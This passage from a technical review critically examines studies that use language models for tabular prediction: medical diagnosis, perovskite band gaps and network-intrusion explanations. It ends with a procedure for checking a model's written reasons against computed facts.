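They conclude that rules help only alongside a description and replace at most about 16 examples. The first conclusion is slightly too strong, because with 16 examples and no description, adding the rules raised AUC by 0.02 to 0.05 for three of the five models.

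The second conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. Adding rules to a prompt that already had 16 examples improved every model, by between 0.007 and 0.081. The examples stopped helping once the prompt included the rules. The experiment also used at most 16 examples, so it can't show how many would make the rules redundant.

These rules are exactly right by design. A real doctor's rules would be right only some of the time and would presumably help less. Since the models applied even exact rules poorly, it makes more sense for a program to apply them and put the results in the prompt, as Rehman and colleagues did with their traffic flags. The model then has a few yes-or-no facts to work from, although its label can still change with the wording of the prompt.

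### Typical values instead of labels

A language model that is poor at interpreting one patient's numbers may still be able to describe roughly what numbers are typical of heart patients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a method called ProtoLLM on this idea in *LLM Empowered Prototype Learning for Zero and Few-Shot Tasks on Tabular Data*. They ask GPT-3.5 about one feature at a time, such as which cholesterol values are typical of people with and without heart disease. They repeat each of these questions ten times, and ask once how important each feature is.

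The average answers for a class form its *prototype*, an imaginary typical patient. If the hospital has labelled patients, it averages them in as well. For class $c$ and feature $j$,

$$\theta_{c,j} = \frac{1}{K + n_c}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{c,j}^{(k)} + \sum_{i \in c} x_{i,j}\right)$$

where $z$ are GPT-3.5's $K$ answers and $x$ are the values of the $n_c$ labelled patients in that class. A new patient's probabilities depend on the distance to each prototype:

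$$D_c = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j - \theta_{c,j})^2} \qquad\qquad p(c) = \frac{e^{-D_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-D_{c'}}}$$

The weights $w_j$ are the importances, scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose GPT-3.5 gives a typical cholesterol of 260 and maximum heart rate of 130 for people with heart disease, and 200 and 160 for healthy people, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two features. The patient in the running example has 245 and 141. Measured in standard deviations (say 50 for cholesterol and 20 for heart rate), the patient's weighted distance is 0.35 from the disease prototype and 0.67 from the healthy one. The probability of disease is therefore 0.58.

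Without any labelled rows, ProtoLLM had an average AUC of 0.761 on nine tables, against 0.698 when GPT-3.5 labelled each row directly. Direct labelling did better on the income table Adult, at 0.872 against 0.837. Four labelled rows raised ProtoLLM's average only to 0.770, partly because ten answers from GPT-3.5 outweigh about two labelled rows per class. The team chose $K$, the number of answers, to make them more robust, but it also determines how much weight the method gives GPT-3.5 relative to the data.

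The next-best method after ProtoLLM was FeatLLM, in which a language model writes rules that become yes-or-no features for a linear classifier. ProtoLLM's AUC was higher by 0.039 with four examples and by 0.016 with 64. Both methods did much better than ordinary few-shot prompting, which had an AUC of 0.652 with four examples. However, in TabLens, Grushina and colleagues found that direct prompting matched or beat FeatLLM at every number of examples. They tested newer models than GPT-3.5, so some of the advantage of these methods may come from GPT-3.5's weakness at labelling rows directly.

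ProtoLLM makes no calls to the language model when it labels a patient, so reordering the patient's features can't change the label. Rewording the questions can still change the prototypes, but only once, for all patients. A program could also generate a faithful reason from the distances, for example that the patient's heart rate is closer to the disease prototype. However, the prototypes may be wrong. A single typical value can't represent a risk that is high at both ends of the range, as when very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous.

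### Guesses as training labels

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Are LLM Knowledge Triggers for Medical Tabular Prediction*, let the language model label rows, but only to train another model. Their method, SERSAL, needs patients' measurements and no true labels:

1. GPT-3.5 reads each patient's values and gives a probability of disease.
2. A small neural network for tables learns to predict these guesses from the values. Networks tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, so the training procedure trusts the guesses that the network picks up easily and treats the other patients as unlabelled.
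3. The small network labels new patients.

The team can also fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the small network's output and start again, but their main results use a single pass. These are some of the AUCs, with averages over all ten medical tables:

| Table | GPT-3.5 asked directly | Small network, GPT-3.5's guesses | Small network, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.719 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| Early diabetes | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.996 |
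| Hepatitis C | 0.685 | 0.851 | 1.000 |
| Stroke | 0.630 | 0.764 | 0.830 |
| Average of ten | 0.751 | 0.842 | 0.887 |

A network can do better than the model whose guesses it learned from. If GPT-3.5 overestimates one patient's risk and underestimates another's for reasons unrelated to their measurements, the network can't predict those errors and learns the underlying pattern instead. But it can learn a consistent error, such as underestimating the risk of every older woman. The diabetes result shows how much error can remain.

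The heart disease test set has only about 61 patients, so the network's lead over the one trained on true labels could easily be chance, but the improvement from 0.719 to 0.914 is too large for that. Yan and colleagues also report AUCs from 0.37 to 0.72 for "random guessing". This is puzzling because the highest is on a table with over 1,000 test patients, where truly random scores would stay within a few points of 0.5. An untrained network could produce such a figure, but they don't explain it.

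### Choosing features for a conventional classifier

In the next design the labels are real, and the language model only suggests what the classifier should look at. Sanatizadeh and colleagues took the features that GPT-4o picked for most rows and gave them to XGBoost, which learned from the training set. They compared this with XGBoost on all the features, and with the best version of their GPT-4o system:

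| Table | GPT-4o predicts | XGBoost, all features | XGBoost, GPT-4o's features | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student depression | 0.827 | 0.896 | 0.867 | 7 of 13 |
| Postpartum depression | 0.920 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 7 of 10 |
| Employee satisfaction | 0.898 | 0.938 | 0.920 | 8 of 62 |
| Students' use of AI tools | 0.533 | 0.421 | 0.474 | 3 of 14 |
| Rental prices | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 5 of 17 |
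| Admission to intensive care | 0.741 | 0.824 | 0.561 | 6 of 17 |

They write that XGBoost was consistently the better final predictor. It was better on five of the six tables, and no method beat chance on the sixth. GPT-4o even had a slight advantage in this comparison, because they selected its best version by its test scores.

GPT-4o's choice of features is harder to judge. Eight of the 62 employee features worked nearly as well as the full set, so a company could use a shorter questionnaire. For intensive care, GPT-4o chose sensible clinical measures such as severity scores and age, but the AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.561. A doctor would probably have approved the list, so the hospital could find the problem only by testing the features on patients with known outcomes.

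GPT-4o also proposed combinations of features. Adding them to the full set raised AUC by 0.003 on student depression and lowered it on rental prices and intensive care. For the employee table, it proposed combining columns that don't exist, such as "engagement_score". This kind of hallucination is easy to catch because a program gives an error when a column is missing, whereas an invented cholesterol level in a sentence causes no error.

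### A comparison of roles in materials science

Jang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, compared more roles on a single problem. The task is to predict a quantity rather than a class, namely the band gap of layered crystals called perovskites. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, measured in electronvolts (eV). The data cover 753 compounds, each with organic molecules, called spacers, between its layers. The test holds out one family of spacers at a time, so every method has to predict band gaps for unfamiliar chemistry.

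| Method | Mean error (eV) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 0.552 |
| GPT-4o, best of 15 prompting methods | 0.461 |
| GPT-4o with compounds retrieved by text similarity | 2.43 |
| Weighted average of retrieved band gaps | 0.304 |
| Nearest neighbours and boosted trees, no language model | 0.122 |
| Same, with GPT-4o used only to group the spacers | 0.111 |

GPT-4o, the best prompted predictor, had a larger error than a constant guess would have. The band gaps have a standard deviation of 0.39 eV, and always guessing the average of the other families would give an error of at most about 0.40 eV. The comparison with the conventional baseline is partly unfair to GPT-4o, because the baseline learned from more than 500 compounds and the plain question included no examples.

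The average error of 2.43 eV probably comes from a software fault. Jang and colleagues attribute it to retrieving compounds with similar names but different band gaps. But every band gap in the data lies between 1.65 and 3.53 eV, so copying the wrong compound's value could not cause an error above 1.88 eV. Answering zero every time would give an average error of 2.43 eV, which suggests that the software recorded failed replies as zeros.

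Using GPT-4o to suggest features, select training examples or set limits on the predictions improved the baseline by less than 2 percent. Only grouping did better. GPT-4o sorted the 313 spacers in nine ways, such as by size or flexibility, and never saw a band gap. For each grouping, a statistical test then checks whether a feature relates to the band gap in the same way in every group:

$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{pooled}} - S_{\text{separate}})\,/\,((G-1)p)}{S_{\text{separate}}\,/\,(N - Gp)}$$

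$S_{\text{pooled}}$ is the squared error of one regression line through all $N$ compounds, and $S_{\text{separate}}$ is the total squared error of separate lines, each with $p$ parameters, for the $G$ groups. A large $F$ means the relationship differs between groups and may not carry over to a new family, so the method drops that feature. The method also ignores any grouping that fails to improve predictions within the training data.

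The gain is small and may not require a language model. In a stricter version of the test, the method reduced the error from 0.123 to 0.117, but keeping only the features most correlated with the band gap also gave 0.117. The grouping cost no more than 37 cents for the whole dataset, while the best prompting method cost 45 dollars on the same compounds.

### A classifier that predicts and a language model that explains

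A hospital that already has a good classifier may want a language model only to explain the labels. Islam and Saha (2026), in *From Detection to Response*, built such a system for network security. Three neural networks label each flow as benign, a denial-of-service attack (DoS) from one source, or a distributed attack (DDoS) from many. They were right for 99.8 percent of flows on one dataset and 95.3 percent on UNSW-NB15. Llama 3 8B then writes a report for the security team.

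The prompt to Llama 3 contains the label, the classifier's confidence, the flow's addresses, five features with their values, and passages retrieved from security manuals. A dictionary supplies a meaning for each feature. For example, if the packets' time-to-live is 245, the prompt includes a note that this is irregular and may indicate faked addresses. Llama 3 does not influence the label, so rewording this prompt can change only the report.

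The design picks the five features by their gradients:

$$\text{importance}(j) = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

This measures how much the classifier's output would move if feature $j$ changed slightly, which can differ from how much the feature contributed. Suppose the probability of an attack rises steeply when the time-to-live passes 200 and then levels off. At 245 the gradient is almost zero, although lowering the value to 64 would change the label. *Integrated gradients* avoid this by adding up the slopes on the way from a reference input $x'$ to the actual one:

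$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{y}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

For their experiments, Islam and Saha also named five features per dataset from their own knowledge of security. They don't make clear which list went into the prompts. If it was this fixed list, the prompt would still describe those features as "most influential in this decision", and Llama 3 would repeat that claim without any computed evidence for it.

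The labels can also introduce errors into the report. To fit UNSW-NB15 into three classes, Islam and Saha counted several other kinds of hostile traffic as DDoS, including reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for weaknesses. When the classifier labels a probe "DDoS", it is correct under this scheme, but Llama 3, given that label, is likely to describe a flood of traffic from many machines that did not occur.

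The evaluation would not detect this because Islam and Saha scored each report by its similarity to a reference text, one per class. The DDoS text describes botnets and distributed sources, so a report can score well by describing them even when that is wrong, and misquoting the flow's byte rate barely lowers the score. Retrieval raised the word-overlap score from 0.47 to 0.63, but the reference texts come partly from the same manuals as the retrieved passages, so the overlap would rise whether or not the reports became more accurate.

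Even a correct list of influential features can lead to a misleading explanation. In *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models*, Biswas, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to two older language models that they had fine-tuned to label network flows. One of the models, RoBERTa, recognised benign traffic mainly by its destination port, which the researchers warn may be a quirk of the dataset. A language model asked to explain the label could easily write that the port normally carries ordinary web traffic. That would be true, but it would present a possible flaw in the classifier as expert knowledge.

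### Letting the model write the program

A language model that can run code can label patients without reading the numbers itself. The hospital gives the model access to the patient records, and the model writes a script that fits a logistic regression or XGBoost classifier, measures its accuracy on held-out patients, and labels new ones. Once the script and the fitted classifier are fixed, the label depends only on the patient's values.

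Sanatizadeh and colleagues suggest that language models should act as data scientists who run conventional tools, but they did not test this. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not allow Claude Opus 4.6 to run code, so its poor results on wide tables are not evidence against this approach. The closest method measured in TabLens has a language model write a decision tree from the task description. Direct prompting did at least as well, but the tree's cut-offs come from the model's memory, whereas the purpose of writing code is to fit them to data.

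How well such a script could do depends mostly on the classifier it fits, and Sanatizadeh and colleagues tested one candidate, AutoGluon. With a fifth of the training rows, at most about 50 patients, AutoGluon's AUC for intensive care averaged 0.798, compared with 0.741 for the best version of the GPT-4o system. On postpartum depression, a fifth of the rows gave 0.942, compared with 0.920 for GPT-4o with examples retrieved from the whole training set. The choice is less obvious with ten labelled patients, where Bigan and Dufour found language models ahead, and with none the script cannot fit a classifier.

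The model can also write a bad script. It might misread a code of 1 as "healthy", or leave in a column that was filled in after the diagnosis and reveals it. Requests worded differently may produce scripts that label some patients differently. The advantage of a script is that a colleague can read it, rerun it and test it on new patients. If the model then summarises the results in prose, the summary can be wrong in the same ways as other explanations.

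### Checking a reason claim by claim

Whichever method chose the label, a hospital can check the written reason against computed facts. Suppose the reason is "Cholesterol is 245, which is above 240, and this makes heart disease more likely." The check has four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The feature is cholesterol, the value 245, the cut-off 240, and the direction is that higher means more disease.
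2. **Compare the value with the row.** The software has to allow for rounding and for units, since 6.3 mmol/L is the same measurement.
3. **Test the cut-off and the direction** on patients whose outcomes the hospital knows.
4. **Change the feature and ask again.** The hospital sends the same patient with a cholesterol of 235, and also resends the original to measure the noise floor.

For the third step, let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rates of disease among the $n_1$ patients above the cut-off and the $n_2$ below it. The difference, with its 95 percent margin of error, is

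$$(r_1 - r_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1} + \frac{r_2(1-r_2)}{n_2}}$$

If heart disease affects 22 of 40 patients above 240 and 18 of 60 below it, the difference in rates is 25 percentage points, give or take 19. The records support the claim that heart disease is more common above 240, but they don't show that 240 is the right cut-off. A cut-off of 220 might separate the patients just as well, so the software should try other values too. With only ten patients, the margin of error would be around 60 points, and the test would be nearly useless.

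The fourth step should compare scores instead of labels where possible, because a patient with many other risk factors may get a "yes" at any cholesterol level. It is easiest when a conventional classifier made the prediction, because a classifier can score thousands of altered rows quickly and gives the same answer every time.

The studies of explanations described earlier each cover only part of this procedure, and Islam and Saha did none of it for their reports. These studies therefore don't show how often the full check would make errors, such as passing a false reason or rejecting a true one.

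Extraction is a likely source of such errors. If software finds each claim 95 percent of the time, it finds all four claims in a reason only 81 percent of the time. It is safer to have the model fill in a form with fields for the feature, the cut-off and the direction. A program then copies the value from the row, runs the tests, and writes the sentence from the claims that pass. The sentence reads less smoothly, but it can't misquote a value such as the patient's cholesterol.

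A reason can pass every test and still omit the feature that most influenced the label. If the patient's sex influenced the label more than cholesterol did, checking the cholesterol claim won't reveal that. To find omissions, the hospital also has to vary the features that the reason doesn't mention. For a row with 20 features, like Bigan and Dufour's, this takes at least 19 more queries per patient.
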